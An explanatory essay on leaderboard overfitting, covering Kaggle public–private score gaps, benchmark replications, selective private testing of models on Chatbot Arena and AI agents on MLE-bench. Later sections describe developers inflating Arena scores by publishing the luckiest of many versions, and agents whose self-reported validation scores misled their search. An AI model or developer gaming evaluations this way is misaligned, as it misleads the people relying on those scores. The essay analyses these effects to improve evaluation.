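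The procedure can miss overfitting to the private examples. Kaggle entrants usually receive these examples without answers, and if a program adapted to them, its private score would also be too high. Roelofs and colleagues assume that this rarely had a large effect.

### Why rank changes prove nothing by themselves

Noise alone can cause a large shake-up when scores are close. Suppose the top fifty teams are within 0.4 points of each other, and that for any two of their programs, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the examples. The difference between two programs' scores on 6,000 private examples then has a standard deviation of 0.4 points from chance alone. A team could easily drop twenty places even if its own score changed by less than half a point.

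A stable ranking doesn't rule out overfitting. When Fregonara and colleagues chose every model's settings on the test set, all the scores rose but the ranking hardly changed, so a comparison of ranks would have missed nearly all of the inflation.

Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their analysis for this reason, but they compared their results with an existing analysis of shake-ups on Kaggle. The two mostly agreed on which competitions had problems, so a large shake-up is a good reason to run the full check.

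### What 120 competitions showed

The study covers classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline. It includes only scoring measures that at least ten competitions used.

| Scoring measure | Competitions | Most submissions to one competition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34 | 35,247 |
| AUC | 40 | 132,097 |
| Mean average precision (for ranked lists, such as recommendations) | 17 | 37,529 |
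| Log-loss | 15 | 54,519 |
| Log-loss with several categories | 14 | 47,044 |

Competitions scored by accuracy allow the most precise analysis, because the number of mistakes can be calculated directly from the score. In 33 of these 34 competitions, a line fitted through all the entries was close to the diagonal, where public and private scores are equal. Roelofs and colleagues also averaged the public score minus the private score over all entries in each competition. Most of these averages were between −2 and +2 points, and they were roughly symmetric around zero. Adaptive overfitting can only push public scores above private ones, so if it were widespread, the averages should have been centred above zero.

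The top 10% of entries showed somewhat larger deviations. In a competition for the insurer Allstate, with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public examples, the best entries did about one point worse on the private set. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because random splits of that size produce gaps with a standard deviation of only about 0.24 points. The cause could be mild overfitting or a small difference between the sets.

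In a speech-recognition competition, the best entries deviated by about as much in the other direction, doing better on the private set. Teams had made 24,263 submissions on only 3,171 public examples. With yes/no answers, the boosting attack could have combined that many random submissions to raise public accuracy from 50% to about 94%.

The p-values are less reassuring. Most of the large competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examined closely had more low p-values than random splitting would produce. The p-values were lowest for the top 10% and closest to what would be expected by chance for first entries. Overfitting would produce this order, but so would selection by public score. With very large test sets, even trivial gaps are statistically significant. A competition on classifying product photos had 530,455 public and 1,237,727 private examples, so at 70% accuracy a gap of 0.15 points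 would have a p-value below 5%.

Roelofs and colleagues conclude that some competitions had mild overfitting, but not enough to change which entries were among the best or how well they performed. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, says the result left its authors "deeply surprised". It also says the study showed that public scores predicted the private ranking remarkably well. That goes beyond the evidence, since the study compared scores and deliberately did not compare ranks.

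### Where public and private scores diverged

Five accuracy competitions had larger average gaps. Roelofs and colleagues looked for causes in the data descriptions and forum discussions, and asked one organiser directly.

| Competition | Submissions | Public examples | Private examples | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding brain activity | 4,507 | 1,745 | 2,313 | Only seven people, divided between the sets by person |
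| Robot surface detection | 1,574 | 852 | 853 | Split was not random |
| Korean machine-learning month | 3,307 | 209 | 209 | Small test set |
| Review sentiment, light version | 3,528 | 400 | 100 | Small test set |
| Text or no text in images | 1,185 | 90 | 210 | Small test set |

The robot competition had the largest gap. Programs had to recognise a floor surface from a robot's movements. Some of the floors sloped, so the robot's orientation revealed its location. To reduce this effect, the organisers cut the recordings into short sequences and assigned different sequences to each set, so the two sets did not follow the same distribution.

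In the smallest competition, chance could easily explain a large gap between public and private scores. With 90 public and 210 private examples, the gap for an entry with 80% accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Chance tends to shift the gaps of similar entries in the same direction, so averaging over 1,185 of them removes little of this noise.

Adapting to a test set also works best when the set is small, so the small size of these test sets doesn't rule out overfitting. The main evidence against overfitting is that the gap shrank among the very best entries. A small public set did not always lead to a large gap, either. A Kaggle competition on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, had 300 public images and 1,634 submissions but was not an outlier.

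The other scoring measures had similar outliers. Two more competitions on brain data, one with 58 people and one with 10, had also split the data by person instead of at random. In several others, entrants knew which examples were public, for instance because the organisers had supplied the two sets in separate files. One competition's private set contained extreme cases missing from the public set. By contrast, the competition with 132,097 submissions, more than 13 for each public example, was not among the listed outliers.

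Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples, counting the public and private sets together, as a reasonable minimum. They base this on the accuracy competitions and say a reliable recommendation needs broader study. With 3,000 public and 7,000 private examples and an accuracy of 80%, the gap between public and private accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.9 points from chance alone. A gap of several points is then clearly worth investigating, whereas with a few hundred examples it could be noise.

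### New test images for old benchmarks

Kaggle's random splits let researchers rule out differences in difficulty as a general explanation. Researchers who want to check an old benchmark usually have no unused private set and must collect new data. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the original source and followed the original labelling instructions.

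Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by between 3 and 15 points, and again the best models lost the least. The relationship was close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

A model that scored 90% on the old images would be expected to score 79.4% on the new ones, and one that scored 95% would be expected to score 87.9%. A gain of five points on the old images therefore corresponded to a gain of about 8.5 points on the new ones, whereas adaptation would make the gain on the new images smaller than the gain on the old.

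The ImageNet replication also shows how much accuracy depends on the choice of images. Recht and colleagues asked online workers to pick out the images that showed a given object, and called the share of workers who picked an image its selection frequency. They then built three test sets from the same pool of new images.

| How Recht and colleagues chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change from the old accuracy |
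|---|---|---|
| To match the selection frequencies of the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled images, but average accuracy on them differs by about 14 points. A difference that large would hide overfitting of a point or two.

Even the careful matching was imperfect because a selection frequency based on a few workers is only an estimate, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Some images get a high estimate by chance, so images with high estimates tend to have lower true frequencies and to be harder than they seemed. After they measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Overfitting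 could account for some of that remainder, but so could other differences between the images.

Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that their results can't exclude overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount. Detecting it would require a new test set from exactly the same distribution. Fregonara and colleagues' experiment shows that such a uniform shift is possible, although it was only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. The shift disappeared on the new images that Recht and colleagues collected, where models with settings chosen on the test set did no better than the others.

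### Other competitions and later studies

An image-analysis challenge passed the public–private check but still rewarded false progress. The task was to trace the borders between nerve cells in microscope images, a step in mapping the brain's connections. Arganda-Carreras, Turaga and colleagues (2015), in *Crowdsourcing the creation of image segmentation algorithms for connectomics*, report that the leaderboard used 10 of the 30 test images. When the organisers scored the first four months' entries on the other 20, the results were very similar.

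The best score on the hidden images was 0.944 at the end of that phase, out of a possible 1. The winning team then published its results, another team built on them, and the best score rose to 0.979. The organisers later noticed that the width of the borders an entry drew could raise its score, although that width has no scientific importance. After they thinned all borders to the same width, the original winner scored 0.978 and the later entry 0.979.

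Nearly all of the later improvement had come from a weakness in the scoring measure. A private set can't reveal this, because the organiser scores it with the same measure. Organisers should therefore also look at some of the best entries directly. The best program in this challenge had scored higher than one of the two human experts, which was a warning sign.

Bönisch and Losaria analysed 15 years of Kaggle competitions, the broadest look at the platform since 2019. For each competition, they averaged the absolute difference between each participant's public and private scores, then divided it by the range of public scores. Apart from a few extreme cases, the result was typically 5–10%, which they regard as evidence that entries generalise well.

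This measure can't separate overfitting from noise, because it ignores the sign of each difference, so lucky and unlucky differences add up instead of cancelling. Suppose public accuracies range from 50% to 90%, and a typical entry scores 80%. With 400 public and 600 private examples, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 2 points, or 5% of the range. A single very bad entry would widen the range and make the percentage look better.

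In the M5 sales forecasting competition, leading teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor that suited only the public period. Teams that relied on cross-validation and left out the factor did better.

In M5, the plots could show the gap between public and private scores but not its cause, because teams had adapted to the public score and the private data also came from a different month. The random-split calculation doesn't apply because the organisers split the data by date. To separate the two causes, they would have needed hidden sales data from the public period that had never been used for scoring.

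M5 also falls outside the main study, which covered only classification. Roelofs and colleagues left open whether overfitting is worse in regression, where programs predict quantities. In 2026, Fregonara and colleagues still listed regression as future work and cited an earlier suggestion that overfitting may be worse there.

*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) gives a small example of ordinary adaptation. It examines a single entry in a competition on measuring muscles in ultrasound images, with a public set of 103 frames. Changes that improved the public score by more than about 0.01 tended to help on the private set too, while those with smaller gains often did not.

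The paper estimates the standard error of such a change at 0.005 to 0.008. A measured gain of 0.003 therefore has only a 60–70% chance of being a real improvement, and keeping only the changes that raise the score makes their benefit look larger than it is. The team had built a safeguard against this from the same public frames, but it did not work.

### Why real entrants overfit so little

Theory allows much larger gaps than most competitions show. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which can all be partly right.

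Overfitting may be limited partly because entrants submit similar programs. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller et al., 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Each additional program therefore adds little to the risk of a misleading score arising by chance.

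Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could test on 50,000 images and still have 95% confidence that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound guarantees this for only about 550 models fixed in advance. An exact calculation, using the models' average accuracy of about 76%, raises the number to 257,397. Allowing for similarity between the models roughly quadruples that, to around a million.

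These figures apply to models fixed in advance. For entrants who adapt to their scores, the paper proves a better guarantee only if every model they might have submitted, after any sequence of scores, resembles one of a fairly small collection. That is plausible for people who use standard methods, but not true of someone who changes individual answers to see how the score changes.

Blum and Hardt offer another explanation, which is that entrants respond only to clear improvements and so behave as if the leaderboard were a Ladder. Their Photo Quality replay fits this idea but does not test it. The ultrasound entry, however, shows that some competitors keep very small gains. Allouah and Duchi show that the protection weakens when a leaderboard reports several criteria at once.

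Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, offer a mathematical account of why ordinary analysts do less damage than attackers. They describe an analyst's knowledge as a state that changes with every new score. A "progressive" analyst gives more weight to recent results. If two such analysts with different histories receive the same score, the difference between their states is multiplied by a factor λ < 1. With λ = 0.5, ten further scores reduce the influence of an old one to about a thousandth.

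For such an analyst and k submissions, an organiser can return scores whose error grows no faster than

√(K log k / n), where K = log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ)

apart from constants and smaller factors. K is 1 for λ = 0.5, about 22 for λ = 0.9 and about 460 for λ = 0.99. For a fixed λ, the error therefore grows with the number of submissions about as slowly as for entries fixed in advance. The boosting attack doesn't fit this description, because its final vote uses the first score as much as the last.

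Zrnic and Hardt also study "conservative" analysts, who rely more on early results and respond less and less to new ones. The guarantee for these analysts holds only if the organiser adds noise to the scores. Both types are based on well-known human biases, but the paper doesn't measure how strong those biases are in real competitors. A competitor who keeps a spreadsheet of all her scores, or combines dozens of old submissions, may forget very little.

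More possible answers also make an attack harder, as Feldman and colleagues showed. This can't explain the results of the 40 AUC competitions, where the answer was always yes or no. Many entrants also test their ideas on their own training data and use the leaderboard mainly as a check, so the public scores influence their programs less than the number of submissions suggests.

### Does limiting submissions help?

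Their results also lead Roelofs and colleagues to question whether common practices such as limiting test-set reuse make machine learning more reliable. They suggest that differences between data sets may be a more pressing problem.

The competitions already had safeguards, which weakens this inference. Kaggle limits submissions, commonly to five a day, and awards prizes based on private-set scores. The study has no comparison group of competitions with unlimited submissions, so the small amount of overfitting could mean that the limits were unnecessary or that they worked.

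When the public set is large and submissions are limited, the gap between public and private scores should be small even if some entrants are attackers. On 59,657 yes/no examples, as many as Allstate's public set had, a simple boosting attack with 450 submissions (five a day for 90 days) gains only about 2 points. A one-point gap there is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if teams could submit 50,000 times.

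The private set also changes entrants' incentives, because inflating a public score does not improve a team's final ranking and may lower it. By contrast, researchers published the scores they received from the ImageNet test server, and a team from Baidu broke the submission limit there. Evidence from Kaggle may therefore not apply to a competition in which the visible score decides the winner.

Defenders of the inference can reply that submission limits apply to each team, but teams shared code and learned from each other, so tens of thousands of public-set scores could have influenced the best entries. The limits also allowed much larger gaps when the public set was small. With 450 submissions on 3,171 yes/no examples, the size of the speech competition's public set, the attack would gain about 8 points, but that competition's best entries did better on the private set than on the public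 set.

Their strongest evidence comes from outside Kaggle. Researchers have the answers to CIFAR-10's test images and to the ImageNet images that Recht and colleagues studied, so they can score as many models as they like. They also aren't judged on a private set, so they have less reason to avoid tuning on those images. Even after years of such use, models that did better on the old images nearly always did better on newly collected ones. This is close to the missing comparison group, though it can't reveal inflation that affects all models equally.

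However, both benchmarks have large test sets, with 10,000 and 50,000 images. Fregonara and colleagues' experiment suggests that selecting on the test set inflates scores more when there is less data. Choosing among the same 30 configurations inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 images in total, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a language task with 2,767 examples in total. Schneider and colleagues describe earlier work that often found a drop from validation to test scores when data sets had about 1,000 observations or fewer.

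The case for a strict submission limit is therefore strongest when the hidden data set is small. The Kaggle study gives little evidence that small sets are safe from overfitting, because three of its five accuracy outliers had at most 500 hidden examples and it can't separate noise from adaptation in those three. The ARC Prize's 100 hidden tasks are also far below the suggested minimum of 10,000 examples. With a large public set and a separate private set, the evidence supports a generous limit, but it doesn't show that having no limit would be harmless.

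An experiment could settle much of this. Lemus and Marshall randomly assigned student competitions to have a leaderboard or not, and researchers could assign submission limits in the same way. Every team in a competition would have the same limit, so none would have an unfair advantage. For each team, the researchers would subtract the public–private gap of its first entry from that of its last, which largely removes the effect of one set being easier than the other. With 4,000 public yes/no examples, the worst-case inflation over 60 days is about 3 points at one submission a day and 12 points at twenty a day. If ordinary entrants produced a fifth of that difference, the average gap would grow by about 2 points more under the looser limit. A few dozen competitions should be enough to detect this.

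## Leaderboards for language models and competitions entered by AI agents

Every competition in the Kaggle study had a final deadline, after which nobody could change an entry. Leaderboards for language models usually stay open indefinitely. Companies keep entering new versions of their models, sometimes testing them on hidden questions that have been in use for years, and some leaderboards let a company test many versions and publish only one. The commercial stakes are also high, and Allouah and Duchi note that this gives developers an incentive to game the rankings.

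If a leaderboard has no end date, worst-case score inflation keeps growing even when submissions are infrequent. With 4,000 hidden yes/no questions, the planning rule allows 32 scores if the organiser tolerates two points of worst-case inflation. A company that tests one new version a week would reach that limit in about seven months. After three years, the worst-case inflation would be about 4.5 points.

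### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The leaderboard Chatbot Arena began in 2023. Its operator, LMArena, now uses the name Arena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points about 51%.

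Visitors keep writing new prompts, so companies can't overfit to a fixed set of hidden questions. But each score depends on a limited number of votes, and a company that can choose among several scores will tend to publish a lucky one.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted the anonymous models on LMArena between January and March 2025. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images. Google tested ten. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard and ran a few private tests for the study. Private testing was common by then. In its *two year celebration*, LMArena reported more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

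The companies didn't have to publish the results of these tests, so they could compare the scores, release the version they liked best and leave the others anonymous. Arena had no fixed limit on these tests, unlike the ImageNet server, where Baidu's team had opened 30 accounts to get around the limit. Arena also had no private set to correct for luck at the end, and the votes that helped a company choose a version could also count towards that version's public score.

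### How much a company gains by choosing

If a company publishes the highest-scoring of several equally good versions, selection alone raises the published score, as it does when an organiser picks the best of many equally good entries. Against equally strong opponents, a score based on v votes has a standard error of about 347/√v points, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6 points for 3,000. The table shows the expected size of this false gain.

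| Versions tested | False gain, 1,000 votes each | False gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation, but these are inconsistent. They report in their summary that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but in their detailed account that testing twenty raises it by about 50. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The gain is proportional to that spread. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

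LMArena also argues that private tests help companies find their best model, which is what a good benchmark should do. Suppose the true quality of the 27 versions has a standard deviation of 20 points. After 3,000 votes each, the highest score would be about 42 points above the average version, with about 38 of those points due to real quality and 4 due to luck. A large gain from private testing can therefore be mostly real, but private testing still gives a company an advantage over a competitor that can test only one version.

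To test the effect on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, which is correct and expected for identical models. A company that could publish either score would still choose 1,069. With intervals of this size, publishing the higher of two identical copies' scores adds about 6 points on average.

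In a second test, two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. This gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked them.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit private tests, for example to three versions per company at a time. With 1,000 votes per version, going from 27 versions to three would cut the false gain from 22 points to 9. But the limit would apply only to simultaneous tests, so a company that tested three new versions every month would still have 36 scores to choose from after a year, unless the leaderboard also published the ones the company rejected.

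LMArena did not adopt a limit. It denied favouring large companies and said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena let companies test several versions, "subject to our system's constraints", and shared the results with them privately. It did promise to mark some scores as provisional until new votes had come in. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added a "preliminary" tag on 18 September 2025. The tag applies to any model that a company tested anonymously before releasing it, until the model has received enough votes after its release.

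Two later versions of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) and *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several versions of a model, with no fixed limit, and see the results privately. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, however, the company can't stop the test or prevent publication of the score.

Picking the highest-scoring of several versions inflates the chosen version's score, and new votes correct this only gradually if the old votes still count. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, and the one with the highest score then receives 2,000 new votes. If all 5,000 votes count, 60% of the false gain remains, or about 8 of the 13 points, whereas none would remain if only the new votes counted. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable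 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though the changelog gives no reason.

New votes also don't help if the public model differs from the tested one. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Under Arena's current policy, a company that wants a score published before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has retested it.

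Private tests can also provide training data, since Arena shares conversations with the companies it tests for. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not apply to human voters. If it does, new votes wouldn't remove the advantage, because new visitors write similar prompts. The model would be better at answering Arena's visitors, but not necessarily at other tasks.

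### How the ARC Prize replaced its hidden tasks

The ARC Prize had the opposite problem, because all four competitions on its puzzles from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks for both the intermediate scores and the final ranking (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). The organisers' estimate of about 10,000 reported scores may be too low, since teams submitted 17,789 entries in 2024 alone.

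*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the replacement tasks, warns that teams may have gradually tuned their programs to these 100 tasks. Nobody measured how much this inflated the results, because that would have required another set of equally difficult, unused tasks.

A second leaderboard, for systems with internet access, did compare scores on two sets of tasks, 400 public and 100 "semi-private". The organisers considered a score overfitted if it differed by more than 10 points between the sets. For a system with a true accuracy of 50% on both, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. One entry scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop, but it can't be attributed to leaderboard feedback, because the answers to the public tasks were available to everyone and the sets may have differed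 in difficulty.

For 2025, the organisers introduced harder tasks and used separate hidden sets for the intermediate leaderboard and the final ranking. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes 120 semi-private tasks for the leaderboard and 120 private tasks for the final ranking. The 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, so the organisers may have given out more scores on the new semi-private tasks in one season than they had estimated for the old set over four competitions. Those scores could no longer directly inflate the final results, because the final tasks were different.

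The final set is still small, at 120 tasks. The winning team solved 24.0% of the private tasks, with a standard error of about 4 points, and the second team solved 16.5%. Fourth and fifth place were 0.14 points apart, less than a fifth of the value of one task. Increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 120 reduces the standard error by only about 9%.

The organisers also test commercial models on the semi-private tasks, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers, where they could leak. A submission limit doesn't reduce this risk, because the risk doesn't depend on the number of scores. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 93% of the original semi-private tasks, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

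That survey also found that only 13 of 66 papers on these puzzles reported both public and private scores. Where both were available, scores were typically 10–20% lower on the private tasks. Systems tested on fewer than 100 tasks averaged 65.6%, compared with 38.8% for those tested on more. Chance errors largely cancel out in an average, so sampling noise can't explain the difference. Researchers may have chosen easier tasks or published mainly their good results.

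The organisers committed to running the 2025 contest again in 2026, alongside the new one with unfamiliar games and a daily submission limit.

### Why AI agents use more of the allowance

Submission limits often work partly because people don't reach them. In the HuBMAP competition, teams made only about 7% of the submissions the rules allowed.

An AI agent can write a program, train it, read the score and try again without human help. If it finishes one experiment every ten minutes and submits each result, it receives 450 scores in about three days. A human team limited to five submissions a day would need 90 days. Eight agents working in parallel would need less than ten hours. A limit of five a day would still prevent this, but organisers can no longer expect entrants to leave most of their allowance unused.

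Agents may also react to scores differently from people. Blum and Hardt suggested that people overfit little because they respond only to clear improvements. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system for machine-learning competitions that keeps a list of all its programs and their scores. The system chooses which programs to develop further by rank, however small the differences in score. With 100 programs on the list, it picks the top one about 29 times as often as the one in fiftieth place. A program that ranks first by luck is therefore chosen as often as one that ranks first because it is clearly better.

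### Validation and test scores on MLE-bench

*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes MLE-bench, the usual test for such agents, which consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. For each competition, the benchmark's makers split the original training data into a new training set and a hidden test set, and they compare an agent's test score with the original human leaderboard. While working, the agent usually has to judge its programs on validation data taken from the training set. It can overfit these data by reusing them, just as entrants can overfit a public set.

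Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier work that measured the effect of choosing the final program by validation score. Choosing the program with the best test score instead raised the share of runs that would have won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This figure overstates what better validation could achieve, because no real entrant could choose this way and the best of many test scores is partly luck.

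They then tested whether stricter scoring would help. In one version of their system, each agent decided how to validate its programs and reported its own scores. In the other, a separate program divided the training data once, keeping 80% for training, 10% for scoring during the search and 10% for choosing the final program. These agents saw scores but not the hidden answers. Both versions worked on 30 of the MLE-bench competitions. The table shows their average percentile on the human leaderboards, where 100 is first place.

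| Time | Agents score themselves | Separate scoring on fixed data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. The agents that scored themselves stopped improving after the first day, while the others kept improving. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the difference to unreliable scoring, not overfitting. Agents that changed their validation split could get a high score from a lucky split, and in some cases a bug in the scoring code gave a perfect score that misdirected all later work.

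The early results support this explanation. The self-scoring agents were already 16 points behind after three hours, before a long search could have caused much overfitting. It also made little difference whether the system chose its final program by the scores used during the search or by scores on the 10% it had kept back. Choosing by test score would have gained only about 4 points more.

The researchers also argue that overfitting would have made test results worse over time, but the results kept improving. This argument is weaker because a program can improve on new data while its score on the reused data rises even faster, as often happens with adaptive overfitting. A better check would track the difference between the two scores as the search goes on. The researchers warn that overfitting could become a problem when agents have more computing power.

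Other work confirms that validation scores are an imperfect guide but doesn't show how much of the problem comes from reuse. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that they gave the right answer about test performance only 72.2% of the time. The paper attributes the errors to differences between data sets as well as overfitting, but sampling noise alone can produce many wrong choices when two programs are almost equally good.

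*KompeteAI* (2025) submitted several agents' solutions to Kaggle itself for the easier competitions in MLE-bench. The comparable systems all won fewer medals on Kaggle than on the benchmark. MLE-bench takes its test data from the original training data, so its test sets can differ in difficulty from Kaggle's, and the drop isn't necessarily due to adaptation.

Human entrants face the same uncertainty. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) reports a best public score of 0.85 in a 2026 Kaggle competition with 4,355 teams, while a submission not selected for the final ranking scored 0.86 on the private set. With only about 500 hidden problems in all, a difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. Patel relied mainly on local validation, which worked well because the same programs had generated the training and hidden problems. An organiser with such a generator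 can also make a new hidden set whenever the old one has been used to score too many submissions.

### What a limit should count

Several safeguards work the same way for companies and agents as for human teams. The organiser should compute the scores, keep a separate test set for the final ranking, and have entrants choose their final version before seeing their scores on that set. On a permanent leaderboard, the organiser can create the equivalent of a final deadline by ranking all current models on new questions, for example once a year.

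Organisers can also run a separate competition for agents, as the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence did with its track for AI models. This keeps agents from competing with people who have less time to experiment, and lets the organiser set a submission limit that suits automated search.

Submission limits usually count a team's entries in a single competition. When that count no longer covers all the feedback that can influence an entry, the limits need a different unit.

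| Situation | What to count |
|---|---|
| A company tests versions privately | Every version that receives a score, whether or not the company publishes it |
| The same hidden set serves for several years | All scores since the set was first used |
| One person or company runs several agents | The scores of all its agents together |

The last rule is as hard to enforce as a ban on multiple accounts, because an operator can register each agent under a different name. None of these limits applies to an agent's experiments on its own training data.

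Counting scores may also be too pessimistic for an agent that makes thousands of attempts but ends up with a simple, standard program. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly check their models on one validation set, and proposes compression as an explanation for why they often overfit little. The counting argument behind the Ladder shows why this could work. Suppose a second agent, which has never seen a score on the hidden data, can rebuild the final program exactly from an instruction of ten tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, only 10⁵⁰ such instructions exist, so there are at most 10⁵⁰ possible final programs.

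A union bound over all of them gives a margin of about 3.9 points on 40,000 hidden examples, however many scores the first agent saw. On 4,000 examples the margin is about 12 points, which is too wide to rank close entries. An organiser could ask finalists for a short description of their method and check whether an agent without leaderboard access can reproduce the result from it.
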